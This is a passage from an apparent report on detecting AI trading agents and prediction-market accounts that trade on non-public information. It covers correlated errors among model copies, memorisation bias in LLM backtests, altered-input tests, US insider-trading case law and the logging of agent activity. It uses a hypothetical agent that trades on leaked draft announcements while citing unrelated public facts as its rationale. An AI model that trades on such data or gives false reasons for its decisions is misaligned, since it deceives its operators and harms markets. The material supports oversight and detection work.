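Researchers have found high correlations in several tasks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer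 than one such item. A study that Wang and Saxena cite found that ten forecasting models in a prediction market were worth about 1.4 independent ones.

Buying models from several companies may not make their trades much less alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, had seven models trade in 64 invented scenarios. They removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then compared what was left. More capable models were more alike, and pairs from the same provider were not significantly more alike than other pairs. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer, and with only 21 pairs, Ross and colleagues could easily have missed such an effect.

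None of these studies measured the correlation between agents' abnormal returns, which is what matters for a screen. The operator can calculate that from its own ledgers.

The formula is also the wrong one for a screen, because it shows how precisely the operator can measure the copies' average result, not how many tests to correct for. With a correlation of 0.3, the best of 1,000 records from copies with no skill would on average look like the best of about 180 independent records, whereas the formula gives 3.3. With a correlation of 0.9, it would look like the best of about four.

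Correlation also makes false flags cluster. Suppose 1,000 honest agents have edges exactly at the ceiling and the false-alarm rate is 1%. If their results are independent, almost every screen will produce about ten false flags. If their results have a correlation of 0.9, about 91% of screens will produce no false flags, and the others will produce more than 100 on average. A sudden 100 flags among copies of one model may therefore reflect a single coincidence. The Bonferroni correction remains valid, but it is much too strict.

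**Pooling the copies' trades.** Pooling the copies' trades can reveal an edge that no single record could show. Suppose 200 copies have each made five trades before earnings announcements. Even a perfect record proves little, since an agent at the 55% ceiling wins five out of five about 5% of the time. Together, the copies traded on 400 different announcements and were right on 260 of them. Copies that traded on the same announcement always took the same side, so each announcement is counted once. If the announcements are independent, a group at the ceiling would do this well only about once in 30,000 times.

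Something the copies have in common probably explains the result, such as a data feed that contains leaked drafts or a model that reads filings better than the ceiling allows. The examiner can test the feed by comparing copies with and without access to it. This comparison is cleaner than one between human traders because every copy has the same underlying skill. The operator only has to make sure that both groups have the same instructions and trade similar shares.

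The examiner could also search for agents that trade at the same times, but this involves far more tests, since a thousand agents form 499,500 pairs. Jaeger and colleagues looked for pairs who traded at the same times among 70,941 corporate insiders at 9,426 companies. They compared insiders only within the same company, which still gave about 231,000 pairs, and divided a 5% false-alarm rate among those pairs. Their calculation assumes that people time their trades independently and at random, which would not be true of copies that react to the same news.

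### Screens for accounts with little history

All these methods need a reasonable number of trades, but someone with a single valuable secret may open an account, bet once and leave. Two research groups have designed screens for such accounts on Polymarket.

**Accounts that trade on one event.** Gómez-Cram and colleagues exclude accounts with few events from their sign-randomization test and added a separate rule for them. According to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, the account must have opened within seven days before the event, traded only on that event, and stopped trading once the event was settled. It must also have traded at least $1,000 and made a profit of at least $1,000.

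The rule flagged 1,950 of about 1.72 million accounts, with an average profit of about $15,000 and a median of about $2,760. Three of the flagged accounts had bet on Maduro's removal and made $626,484 between them. The largest of the three profits, $409,882, is within a dollar of the figure in Van Dyke's indictment, although the researchers have not confirmed that the account was his.

*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* objects that nobody has measured the rule's precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to insiders. Someone who joins during a dramatic news event, makes one good bet and loses interest would fit the rule. So would a trader who opens a new account for every event to protect their privacy, or someone who opens an account to collect a sign-up bonus. Because the rule covers so many accounts, wrongly flagging just one innocent account in 1,000 would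 produce about 1,700 of the 1,950 flags.

The Maduro accounts don't settle the question, because the researchers used that case to motivate the rule. The researchers also found that the flagged accounts' net buying strongly predicted how events turned out. This result is largely circular, since an account had to make $1,000 to be flagged, and most accounts that made that much must have backed the right side.

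**Wallets that win long shots.** The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's August 2026 classification covers 12,355 wallets that placed 78,496 long-shot bets. The Collective divides the wallets into 7,761 "Small Fish", 3,278 high-volume "Whales", 760 partly automated "Bots" and the 556 "Orcas" mentioned earlier, which it considers the most likely to be insiders.

Task & Purpose reports that the 152 Orcas in military markets staked $2 million on military long shots, or about $13,000 each. Since a bet had to be at least $2,500 to count, they averaged at most about five bets each. Just over half of all military long shots win, so about half of the wallets that placed only one would have a perfect record. Some of those winners may be insiders, but a perfect record is not enough to identify them.

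| Screen | Conditions that don't depend on winning | Conditions that depend on winning |
|---|---|---|
| Single-event accounts | New account, one event, at least $1,000 traded, no trades afterwards | Profit of at least $1,000 |
| Orcas | One or two types of market, large bets at long odds | At least 75% of long shots won |

Orcas earned an average return of 132%, while Whales and Bots lost 2% and 1%, according to Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*. Much of that difference arises because wallets must meet a win-rate condition to count as Orcas. Over half of the Orcas placed their first long shot within two days of opening an account, which is more informative because the definition does not require it. Comparing Orcas with equally specialised wallets that lost their bets, and so can't be Orcas, would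 be more useful than comparing them with Whales and Bots.

The two screens also disagree about the best-known case, Van Dyke. Gillison (2026) reports in *More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets* that he is not among the 152 because he built up his position too slowly. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective accepts that some Orcas may simply have been lucky.

Both groups could remove the conditions that depend on winning and then test the win rate against the prices paid. They could also apply the revised rule to future events before anyone knows the results. Suppose the revised rule flags 100 accounts betting on 100 unrelated events at an average price of 20 cents. If nobody has inside information, about 20 should win. If 45 win, and insiders always win, then about 31 of the 100 are probably insiders and the other 14 winners got lucky. This test would give the first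 real estimate of the rule's precision, though it would count anyone with unusual skill as an insider.

### Retesting flagged agents on fresh trades

The best way to deal with flags from a large screen is to retest the flagged agents on new trades, if they are still trading. In the first example, the screen flagged 90 dishonest agents and 99 honest ones. A second test would flag about 81 of the dishonest agents again but only about one of the honest ones, so the share of false flags would fall from 52% to about 1%. If only one agent in 1,000 misuses information, the share would fall from 92% to about 11%.

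A second test should use new trades. Harvey and Liu warn that historical data set aside for this purpose are not truly fresh, because researchers already know what happened in that period and may adjust a strategy until it passes. Splitting an existing record also leaves fewer trades for each test.

Suppose a screen of 1,000 agents at the 1% level flags 20, including the invented agent. The operator keeps the 55% ceiling and waits for each flagged agent to make another 180 pre-earnings trades. It now corrects for 20 tests rather than 1,000, so it divides the 5% false-alarm rate by 20 to get 0.25%. An agent must win at least 119 of the 180 new trades to stay flagged. An agent at the ceiling would win 99 on average and would reach 119 about once in 600 times. One with a true win rate of 70% would reach it about 89% of the time.

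The invented agent's true win rate is probably below 70%, though, because a screen tends to select agents that have been lucky as well as good. If it is 65%, the retest would flag the agent only about 41% of the time, so the operator might want to wait for more trades or use the betting method described earlier, which lets it check results as they arrive. Either way, the earlier 98 wins must not count towards the retest.

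A retest filters out lucky agents, but honest agents with real skill will pass again. It may also miss an agent that has lost its source of information, or that learns about the investigation and changes its behaviour. And it can't help with accounts that have stopped trading, which are the ones the single-event rule selects.

Investigators have to look at other evidence for those accounts, and they can examine only a few in detail. Polymarket has investigated "dozens" of bets on the US midterm elections and referred at least two cases to the CFTC, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026).

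A trader's other accounts sometimes provide the missing history. In November 2026, the New York Times reported that researchers at Vanderbilt University had flagged large bets that a trader placed on two Senate races before favourable polls came out. In *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, Abrams (2026) traced linked wallets and found a long record of similarly large and risky trades. The trader may also have placed $153,000 of the bets ten minutes after one of the polls came out. Two experts who reviewed these findings said the evidence did not strongly suggest foul play.

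## Telling non-public information from memory, speed and skill

Once a test has ruled out luck, an agent's large edge may come from remembering the outcomes, reacting faster than other traders, reading public information better, or knowing something that isn't public. Memory and speed should be checked before skill, because timestamps are often enough to rule out those two, while ruling out skill usually takes an experiment.

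### Memory of past outcomes

Language models learn from articles written after the events they describe. A model that has read about a share tripling in 2020 can look like a skilled forecaster when tested on 2020 prices. This is a form of look-ahead bias, which arises whenever a test gives a trader information that did not exist at the time of the trade.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) looked for this bias with four experiments in *Profit Mirage*. They first ran five published trading systems (FinMem, FinAgent, QuantAgent, FinCON and TradingAgents) on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The systems traded Nasdaq-100 shares in the second and third quarters of 2021 and again in the second half of 2024. The market rose by almost the same amount in both periods, 13.8% and 13.4%, but in 2024 the systems' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower and their returns 50% to 72% lower.

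Memory is a plausible cause, but this comparison can't separate it from other causes. A Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4, so a fall from 3 to 1.5 would not be unusual for one system by chance alone. All five systems did worse, but they used the same model to trade the same shares in the same months, so their results are not independent. The market may also have become harder to beat between 2021 and 2024.

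The second experiment was an altered-input test, which changes what an agent reads and checks whether its decision changes. Li and colleagues chose 30 important dates between January 2022 and June 2023 for each of ten large companies. They rewrote or removed events such as earnings reports, replaced price histories with averages or random movements, and altered figures such as price-earnings ratios. FinMem kept its original prediction in 82% of cases. Even TradingAgents, the most responsive system, kept its original prediction in 69%.

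Li and colleagues conclude that the systems mostly recite what they have memorized, but a system can be this consistent without remembering anything. One that ignored its inputs and randomly predicted a rise nine times out of ten would also repeat itself 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A better test would make the same alterations to inputs from after the training cutoff, when memory can't help, and check whether the predictions became more responsive.

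The other two experiments are more convincing. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 a total of 2,000 questions about the same 18 months, such as Nvidia's closing price on a particular day. A price within 1% got full marks, and one within 3% got half. The models averaged 85% on prices and 93% on how shares had reacted to events.

The researchers also trained two small models on market data for the 30 Dow Jones companies from 2020 to 2022 and tested them on the first half of 2022, which was part of the training data. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. Accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth. This shows that exposure to past outcomes can improve a test result while making real forecasts worse.

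### Whether newer tests agree

Newer tests agree that models remember market outcomes, but they disagree about how much this adds to profits.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama 3.3 70B only a company's name, ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down, with "unknown" as a third option. They measured recall as the total probability the model assigned to "up" and "down". For the day after Kodak announced a large government loan in July 2020, when its shares at one point rose 318%, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. Average recall fell almost to zero for dates after the model's December 2023 training cutoff.

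Gao and colleagues then tested whether this recall affected the model's forecasts from news headlines. A one-step improvement in the forecast, such as from neutral to positive, was associated with a 0.21% higher return the next day. This association was about a third stronger when recall was one standard deviation higher. They found a similar but smaller effect when the model used earnings calls to predict companies' investment. In the headline test, recall made no significant difference in 2024, after the cutoff. This is consistent with the memory explanation, but recall was close to zero for almost every company, which left little variation to test.

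*DatedGPT* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison between versions of a model trained with and without text from after the test date. Without the later text, the Sharpe ratio was 4%, 12% and 41% lower for three models, while a fourth showed no such pattern. These falls are all smaller than those in *Profit Mirage*, perhaps because small research models remember fewer details than GPT-4o.

Memory brought no visible profit in Wang's benchmark. GPT-5.6 Luna could recall how many shares had moved in 2022, but when it traded that year's market with company names hidden, its average return was 3.0 percentage points a year below what its exposure to the market and common investment styles would give. In 2026, which was mostly after its training cutoff, its return was 3.5 points above that benchmark. Neither figure is statistically significant, and a benefit from memory would have made 2022 the better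 year. Runs with real company names produced no significant gains either. Wang's typical run was too short to detect an advantage of a few percentage points, but these results show that a model can recall an outcome without making money from it.

Results from periods after the models' training cutoffs are more consistent. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites StockBench, a benchmark that used market data from March to July 2025 to avoid testing models on data they had seen in training. Most language-model agents tested on it did no better than buying and holding the shares.

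A successful recall test gives an examiner reason to distrust a backtest, but it does not prove that memory produced the profit. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) points out that giving the agent only documents from the period does not rule out recall, because the model may have learned the outcome in training. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) proposes a useful benchmark, a portfolio based entirely on what the model remembers about past returns. If the agent's strategy earns nothing beyond that portfolio, memory could account for all of its edge.

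As with a replay, it is safer to use only trades made after the training cutoff. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) notes that a model's knowledge can end months before the date its vendor reports. Trades made after the reported date would still be uncontaminated, but comparing results before and after that date would understate the effect of memory, because some of the earlier trades would come from months the model knew little about.

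### Why memory cannot explain live profits

A model can't remember an event that had not happened when its training ended. If an agent buys shares on Tuesday and the company reports its earnings on Wednesday, no article about the share price's reaction existed when the agent decided. If the invented agent's 140 trades all went through a broker before the announcements, the broker's timestamps rule out memory of the outcomes, and the examiner doesn't need to test the model for it.

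The examiner should still check that the whole ledger records live trading, because a developer may have joined a backtest to a shorter record of real trades. The examiner should also ask what the operator trained the model on. Suppose a bank trains its agent on internal emails, and one of them mentions an unannounced takeover. The model might later trade on that plan without opening any confidential files. This is technically memory, but the agent is still using non-public information. Its access logs would show nothing unusual, so the examiner should look in the training data.

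### Comparing orders with the first public report

To test speed, the examiner compares when the agent sent each order with when the news first became public. An event study also requires the publication time.

Suppose a filing becomes public at 4:02:10 p.m., and the clocks that timestamp the filing and the agent's orders are both accurate to within a second. An agent that sends its order at 4:02:14 may have reacted to the filing, but one that sends it at 4:01:50 cannot have. The time of the trade itself is less useful, because an order sent before the filing became public may not be filled until after it.

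Trading quickly on news about large companies gives only a brief advantage. In the 2026 price data, Wang found that the price move remaining an hour after a headline's publication was not measurably above zero. An agent that usually buys these companies' shares the day after the news is therefore unlikely to owe its profits to speed.

The invented agent cannot have been reacting to the earnings announcements, because it traded before them. It might have reacted quickly to earlier news, such as a competitor's results. But large companies are in the news so often that almost any trade will follow some headline. The examiner should check whether more of the agent's orders fall in the first few minutes after relevant headlines than would if they were placed at random times. If so, the delay test described earlier can show whether the agent's edge depends on trading that quickly.

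**Following other traders.** A fast trader on Polymarket can also buy early without inside information, because everyone can see the trades on its blockchain. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective describes bots that look for signs of insider trading and alert people to bet in the same markets. Someone who follows these alerts may buy hours before the news and win. Their purchases should come shortly after another wallet's in one market after another, so copying doesn't explain an account that is regularly the first to buy.

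The Collective also mentions high-frequency traders who profit by trading after an event but before the market officially closes. An examiner who treats the closing time as the time of the news may mistake their bets for foresight.

### Changing the facts the agent cites

Profits that continue for years don't show whether a trader has skill or non-public information. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* compares a wallet that is good at finding mispriced basketball bets with one that trades on classified information. The sign-randomization test could classify both as skilled. In the paper, 44% of skilled accounts passed the test again, compared with about 10% of skilled fund managers in published studies. Persistence this strong could come from unusual talent or from a reliable source of non-public information.

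If the agent is a program, the examiner can also run an altered-input test on the facts its rationale cites. This test measures which information the agent's decisions depended on, whereas the replay described earlier measures what the agent could have earned from public information.

The examiner starts with the saved inputs and the original version of the model, and reruns some decisions unchanged to see how often the agent's answer varies anyway. The examiner then removes the cited fact or reverses it, so that a filing that reported growing orders now reports shrinking ones. The change has to cover every document that repeats the fact. The examiner also alters a fact that the agent did not cite, as a comparison, because any strange edit might affect the decision.

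Suppose the examiner takes the invented agent's 50 earnings trades in companies whose draft announcements were in the shared folder and reruns each trade once under each condition.

| Information given to the agent | Times it made the same trade |
|---|---|
| Everything it originally had | 46 of 50 |
| Cited facts reversed | 43 of 50 |
| Shared folder removed | 15 of 50 |

Reversing the facts that supposedly justified the trades made little difference, while removing the folder stopped most of the trades. This would be strong evidence that the stated thesis was not the real reason for these trades, and that the agent's decisions depended on something in the folder.

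### What a null result shows

Suppose the examiner has no suspected source of information to remove, and knows only that reversing the cited facts did not change the agent's decisions. This result casts doubt on the rationale, but it does not show that the agent had non-public information. The agent may have relied on other public facts that supported the same decisions, or it may follow a simple rule, such as buying every share that has recently risen, and add a reason afterwards.

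The test may also be too small. If the reruns in the example are independent, the difference between 46 and 43 is 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 18, so the cited facts might still decide almost one trade in five. Including a change that ought to matter helps check that the test can detect an effect. For example, in one of Wang's experiments, a prompt rule asking for 30% cash in uncertain or risky markets reduced the share of GPT-5.6 Luna's portfolio held in stocks by 30.3 percentage points, and it had an effect in all six pairs of runs.

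The examiner should also assess decisions and profits separately, because an agent can give an accurate rationale and still be wrong about where its profits come from. Besides removing headlines, Wang gave agents headlines about the wrong companies and compared 18 of these runs with otherwise identical ones. The agents had cited news as the reason for 29% of their original decisions, but the wrong headlines had no clear effect on returns, which were 2.2 percentage points lower on average, with an interval from 5.3 points lower to 1.1 points higher.

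A decision that changes when the cited public fact is removed doesn't rule out the use of non-public information either. Suppose an agent receives tips but trades on them only if it can find a public fact to use as an excuse. Removing that fact will stop the trade, even though the agent's whole advantage came from the tip. To detect this, the examiner has to run the agent with only the public facts, only the private source, both, and neither. This agent would trade only when it had both, whereas one that relied on public filings would also trade with the public facts alone.

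### The disputed Senate bets

Nobody can rerun a human trader's decision with different inputs, so investigators have to compare the explanations using the trader's history and timing. For example, The New York Times reported on November 6, 2026, that the Vanderbilt researchers flagged the disputed Senate bets mentioned earlier because the trader placed them before the release of polls in Michigan and Nebraska that favoured the same candidates.

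Rybaltowski (2026), in *Researchers detect suspicious activity on El-Sayed, Ricketts' trades at 2026 Midterms*, reports that the Vanderbilt team examined two oddly timed six-figure trades on Abdul El-Sayed, who won in Michigan. A leak was possible in principle. In May, a campaign staffer had told NPR (2026) about receiving tips on unreleased polls and buying before a poll came out if it was better for the candidate than the prediction-market odds suggested.

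Abrams, writing for the cryptocurrency news site The Block, argued that the wider record suggested other explanations. The trader had a history of large, risky trades and may have bet $153,000 on Nebraska after the poll there came out. The Times had also reported that the trader kept the bets until Election Day instead of selling after the polls, and bet on the Michigan race while the Times/Siena poll was still under way.

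The trading history makes the size of the bets less surprising, but people who often bet large amounts can also receive tips. The trader held until Election Day, which is weak evidence against a leak, because advance knowledge of a poll is most valuable for trading on the price jump when the poll is released. Still, someone who trusted a leaked poll might have held for the full payout. The timing of the Michigan bet means the trader could not have seen the poll's final results before placing it, although somebody involved in the poll might have seen early responses.

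If their timing is right, the Nebraska bets would be the strongest evidence for an innocent explanation, because a fast reader of public news would buy ten minutes after a poll. But The Block inferred the timing by matching blockchain deposits to trades on Kalshi, and even if the match is correct, the innocent explanation would cover only those bets.

The examiner also needs to check whether chance could explain the timing that raised the original suspicion. If a race has a new poll every three days, a bet at a random time has a one in three chance of falling within the day before a poll. The examiner would need to count how often the timing was this good across all the trader's election bets, including those followed by unfavourable polls. Evidence that the trader had contact with somebody who saw the results early would be more useful than any of these patterns.

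### Explanations and the records needed to check them

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of outcomes | An edge in backtests before the training cutoff that disappears in live trading | Broker timestamps, exact model version, training dates and any later training data |
| Speed | Orders just after news becomes public, and an edge that a short delay removes | Times at which the agent sent its orders, and the earliest public time of each news item |
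| Following other traders | Purchases that repeatedly come soon after those of another account | The order of all trades in each market, and any alerts the agent received |
| Skill with public information | An edge wherever the thesis applies, and decisions that change when the relevant public facts do | Every document and price the agent received, its instructions and its model version |
| Non-public information | An edge limited to the companies and periods that a source covers, and trades that stop without the source | Access logs, messages, saved inputs and the dates on which access began and ended |

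## What a flag can prove, and what to do with it

A flag on the invented agent means that its stated thesis probably does not explain its profits. To conclude that the agent used non-public information, an examiner must also show that it received the information before it traded and that the information affected its decisions. Insider trading also requires a breach of a legal duty. Larger profits can't prove any of these things. US judges have mostly agreed on that but have differed over how much other evidence is enough.

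### Large profits with no known source

In August 2010 Luis Sanchez, a private investor in Madrid, bought $47,499 of call options on Potash, a Canadian fertiliser company. A call option is the right to buy a share at a set price before a set date, and it can gain many times its cost if the share price jumps. Four days after his last purchase, Potash announced that it had rejected a takeover bid from the mining company BHP. The shares rose about 27%, and Sanchez made $496,953, a return of 1,046%.

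The SEC had good reasons to be suspicious. Sanchez had never invested in a fertiliser company. He had to ask his broker for permission to trade options, urged it to hurry, and placed his first orders within ten minutes of the market opening. He said he had relied on a signal in the price chart, a later confirmation and his intuition that he should buy when the market was "peaceful", but the S&P 500 fell 2.85% on the day he decided to buy. Some of the research he showed the SEC was published after he started buying.

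In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Juan Jose Fernandez Garcia*, Judge Aspen granted Sanchez summary judgment in December 2011, ending the case without a trial because no reasonable jury could have found for the SEC. He agreed that the late articles could not have informed the trades and that Sanchez's explanation raised significant questions. But the SEC could not say who had tipped Sanchez, what they had told him or when. Aspen wrote that "some connection to an insider is essential" and that without one, a doubtful explanation supported only a suspicion.

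The SEC had sued a second man over the same options. Juan Jose Fernandez Garcia ran a derivatives division at Banco Santander, which was advising BHP. He turned about $13,700 into roughly $590,000, then settled, giving up his profits and paying a $50,000 penalty. The only established links between him and Sanchez were that both lived in Madrid and used the same broker, which had about 158,000 customers.

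The size of Sanchez's return is weaker evidence than it looks. He multiplied his money about 11.5 times, and by Ville's inequality a buyer at fair prices has up to a 1 in 11.5 chance of doing that. His broker noticed the account because it had made money. He had also made risky bets before, losing more than €1.2 million in 2007 on warrants, which are similar to options. The timing is harder to explain, but many people buy call options on large companies every week, and a few will happen to buy just before a takeover bid.

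### Access to information and proof of receiving it

Access to confidential information strengthens a case, but judges also want evidence that the trader saw it. Aspen describes *SEC v. Horn*, in which a doctor made about $870,000 trading shares and options of the company whose eye clinics he worked in. Two of his offices displayed internal sales reports. The SEC could not show which reports he had read or when, and the judge ended that case before trial too.

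One documented meeting made the difference for Hahn Truong, who managed a software group at Molecular Dynamics. He sold about 30,000 of the company's shares on March 17 and 18, 1994, three weeks before it announced poor sales and the price fell 38%. The SEC argued that he could have seen papers or overheard colleagues in the open-plan office. In *SEC v. Truong* (2000), Judge Williams replied that "Suspicious trading by itself cannot suffice", and that by the SEC's reasoning almost everyone in Silicon Valley would have access to confidential information.

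On March 22, Truong attended a meeting where, according to the evidence, his manager discussed a hiring freeze and spending cuts. Over the next two days, his brother sold short 15,000 shares with Truong's money. Williams ruled that a jury should decide about those trades, even though he found the brother's explanation credible.

Christopher Clark was a mortgage broker whose brother-in-law, William Wright, was corporate controller of CEB. On December 9, 2016, CEB's board accepted the price Gartner had offered for the company, and Clark started buying CEB call options the same day. He emptied his wife's retirement account, borrowed at 9% interest and took out a loan against his car.

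Clark made a profit of about $245,000 on $33,050, a return of over 740%. His son made over 1,000% on similar options that Clark had told him to buy. Herrick's *Investor Wins Rare Victory Against SEC's Time-Tested Theory* (2021) reports the SEC's allegation that Clark's other investments had returned only 16% between 2008 and 2019. It adds that Clark said he had lost his phone two days before he was due to hand it over.

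The trial judge first let the case go to a jury, then stopped the trial in December 2021 after hearing the SEC's evidence. A&O Shearman's *Federal Court Dismisses SEC Insider Trading Case* (2021) explains that he found the case too speculative without actual evidence of a tip. According to Herrick, the ruling rejected statistical improbability as proof. On appeal, though, the main dispute was whether Wright knew about the merger by December 9.

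A close friend of Wright's at CEB knew about the merger by late November, but testified that he told Wright only during a business trip that began on December 11. But on December 8, Wright had already told recruiters by email that he was working on the merger. In *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Christopher Clark*, Judge Quattlebaum (2023) held that a jury could infer that Wright knew and had told Clark. The judge relied on the timing, the borrowing, the profits, Clark's lies to the FBI about his son's trades, and Clark's history of almost always betting that CEB's shares would fall.

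The appeal court reversed the decision but stressed that it was not finding Clark liable. Clark settled in November 2023, shortly before a second trial, according to Law360's *SEC v. Christopher Clark*. The reversal is good news for investigations based on data analysis, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC Insider Trade Investigations Buoyed in Appeals Court Ruling* (2023) presents it, but only up to a point. Sanchez had the higher return, and contradictions undermined less of his case, but the main difference between the two is that Clark regularly talked to someone who probably knew about the deal.

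An examiner would learn more from Clark's 18 purchases of put options than from his single 740% return. According to a footnote in the opinion, he bought these options, which gain value when a share falls, between 2008 and 2016, and CEB's price fell after 15 of the purchases. If falls and rises are equally likely and the purchases were independent, the chance of at least 15 falls is about 1 in 265. A buyer at fair prices has up to a 1 in 8 chance of matching the 740% return. The SEC had not sued over the put options, and some of them may have been bets on the same announcement, which would weaken the result.

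### Why statistics were enough in World Tree

Wesley Perkins ran World Tree, a small investment adviser in Louisiana. He bought shares in large blocks and later decided which accounts would receive them. An adviser who does this can commit a fraud called cherry-picking, which means waiting to see which trades make money, keeping those and giving clients the rest. Perkins made 90% of his allocations after the market closed.

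The SEC's expert, Cathy Niden, found that from 2012 to 2015 the profitable trades had gone mostly to Perkins, his business partner and most of their clients, while one client and his company received the losing ones. She put the chance of such a pattern at less than one in a million if Perkins had ignored how the trades performed on their first day. Perkins said, among other things, that the losing accounts had more money and so more trades, but the judge did not believe him. The SEC won the case in January 2021, and the court ordered Perkins and his firm to give up $347,947 in profits.

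Perkins argued on appeal that the SEC had no direct evidence. Judge Higginson (2022), in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. World Tree Financial, L.L.C*, upheld the judgment and said that statistics can prove a fraud if they are reliable. The trial judge had other evidence, including World Tree's admission that it deleted its allocation records every day.

Statistics could prove more here than in the insider-trading cases because nobody had to show that Perkins had access to the information. Anyone who allocates trades after the market closes can see which ones made money. Once the judge had ruled out chance and rejected the innocent explanations, it followed that Perkins had acted knowingly. An equally small probability in Sanchez's case would have left open whether he knew anything about the bid.

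Courts sometimes accept innocent explanations. Higginson contrasts World Tree with *SEC v. Slocum, Gordon & Co.*, where similar statistics did not prove cherry-picking. The judge there accepted that the pattern came from a legitimate trading strategy, and believed an employee who had processed nearly every trade and said she would have known about any cherry-picking.

### Intent and false explanations

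The economist Tiago Duarte-Silva and the lawyer Nicolas Morgan argue against inferring intent from statistics in *Counterarguments to SEC Statistical Analysis in Enforcement Actions and Inquiries* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). An adviser may use aggressive options for himself and cautious ones for clients, or a client's losing option may be a hedge that offsets gains elsewhere. A pattern over three years may come from only a few months. They cite the SEC's former chief economist Craig Lewis, who thought such analyses should produce signals for further investigation.

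These checks are useful, but one of the arguments made alongside them is weak. It concerns an adviser whose own option trades gained an average of 6% on the first day, while his clients' trades lost 5%. The argument is that this 11-point gap looks less unusual because such options can move by about 20 points in a day. That would matter for a single trade, but averages over many trades vary much less. If each group had 100 independent trades with a standard deviation of 20 points, the gap between their averages would have a standard error of only 2.8 points, and an 11-point gap would be very unusual.

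In an insider trading case, a p-value can't show what the trader knew. But direct evidence of intent is rare, and courts let juries infer it from circumstances. Someone with an honest reason usually has less need to invent another, so a false explanation can be one of those circumstances, and it counted against both Clark and Perkins.

How strongly a false explanation suggests guilt depends on how often innocent traders also give one. If 80% of guilty traders and 20% of innocent ones do, a false explanation multiplies the odds of guilt by four. If 60% of innocent traders do, it raises the odds by only a third. Innocent people sometimes forget their reasons, or lie to protect a relative. Language models may give false explanations more often, because they can make up a reason after the decision without trying to hide anything, as Shkolnikov's experiment with the ten secret options showed.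 A false rationale from an AI agent is therefore a good reason to investigate but weak evidence of intent.

### A small p-value is not a small chance of innocence

Niden's one-in-a-million figure was the chance of seeing the pattern if Perkins had ignored first-day returns. It was not the chance that he was innocent, which also depends on how plausible the other innocent explanations were. In *Slocum*, the judge could accept that the pattern was not random and still find no fraud.

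The difference can be very large. Suppose one agent in 1,000 misuses information and has a true win rate of 70%, while all the others are exactly at the 55% ceiling. The invented agent's record of 98 wins out of 140 is about 740 times as likely for an agent that misuses information as for an honest one, but there are 999 times as many honest agents. It would therefore have a 57% chance of being innocent, despite its p-value of 1 in 5,000.

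### What an agent's logs can add

An operator can often get the evidence that the SEC lacked against Horn. If the agent's software records every document and message the agent receives, the operator can check whether and when the agent opened a confidential file.

Suppose the logs show that the invented agent opened a company's draft announcement before 41 of its 50 trades in the companies covered by the shared folder. The agent then clearly had the information, but it may not have used it. Williams explains that courts disagreed in 2000 about how to establish use. One appeal court required prosecutors in criminal cases to prove that the information was a significant factor in the trade, while another allowed a strong inference of use from possession in civil cases. Later that year, the SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1, under which being aware of the information is generally enough.

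An operator can test whether a program used a piece of information, whereas a court can only infer this about a person. In the earlier example, the agent repeated only 15 of the 50 trades after the examiner removed the folder.

Logs can also help clear an agent, but only if they are complete. A log of prompts and answers won't include a draft that the agent opened through another program, or a message from another agent. Rerunning the decisions using only what the logs contain is one way to check for gaps. The invented agent made the same trade in 46 of 50 reruns with its original inputs, so the logs probably include whatever drove those decisions. If only 15 of the reruns had matched, something important might be missing.

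Even complete logs don't establish who is responsible. Fraud under the main US rule requires an intent to deceive or severe recklessness, which Higginson describes as an extreme departure from ordinary care. It is unclear how this applies to a program's own decisions, so a court would probably look at the people who connected the folder and supervised the agent. An operator that saw a flag and ignored it would find it harder to claim ordinary care.

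The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, added AI agents as a topic in its 2026 oversight report, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's *GenAI* page warns that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make an agent's results hard to trace. It suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and consider how to monitor an agent's access to data and track its actions. These are only suggestions, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision and record-keeping apply to AI as they do to any other tool.

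*FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI*, from the law firm Snell & Wilmer, advises firms to go further by logging every tool the agent uses, every piece of data it fetches and the steps behind its decisions, and by keeping these logs as regulatory records. That standard is more useful for this check.

*FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes the safeguards suggested in FINRA's 2027 report, which came out on December 7, 2026. They include detailed activity logs, narrow access to systems, clear authority to shut an agent down, and keeping agents out of trading systems altogether. The operator of an agent that places its own orders can't follow the last suggestion, and so has more reason to follow the others.

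### A graded response for an operator

An operator has to decide what to do while it is still unsure whether a flagged agent has done anything wrong. Let p be the probability that the agent is misusing information, F the cost of a step if the agent is honest, and M the loss the step prevents if it is not. The step is worth taking if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

p > F ÷ (F + M)

The costs in this table are invented, but they show why some steps need much stronger evidence than others.

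| Step | Cost if the agent is honest | Loss prevented if it is not | Worth taking if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the logs | $500 | $100,000 | 0.5% |
| Examine the inputs | $10,000 | $200,000 | 5% |
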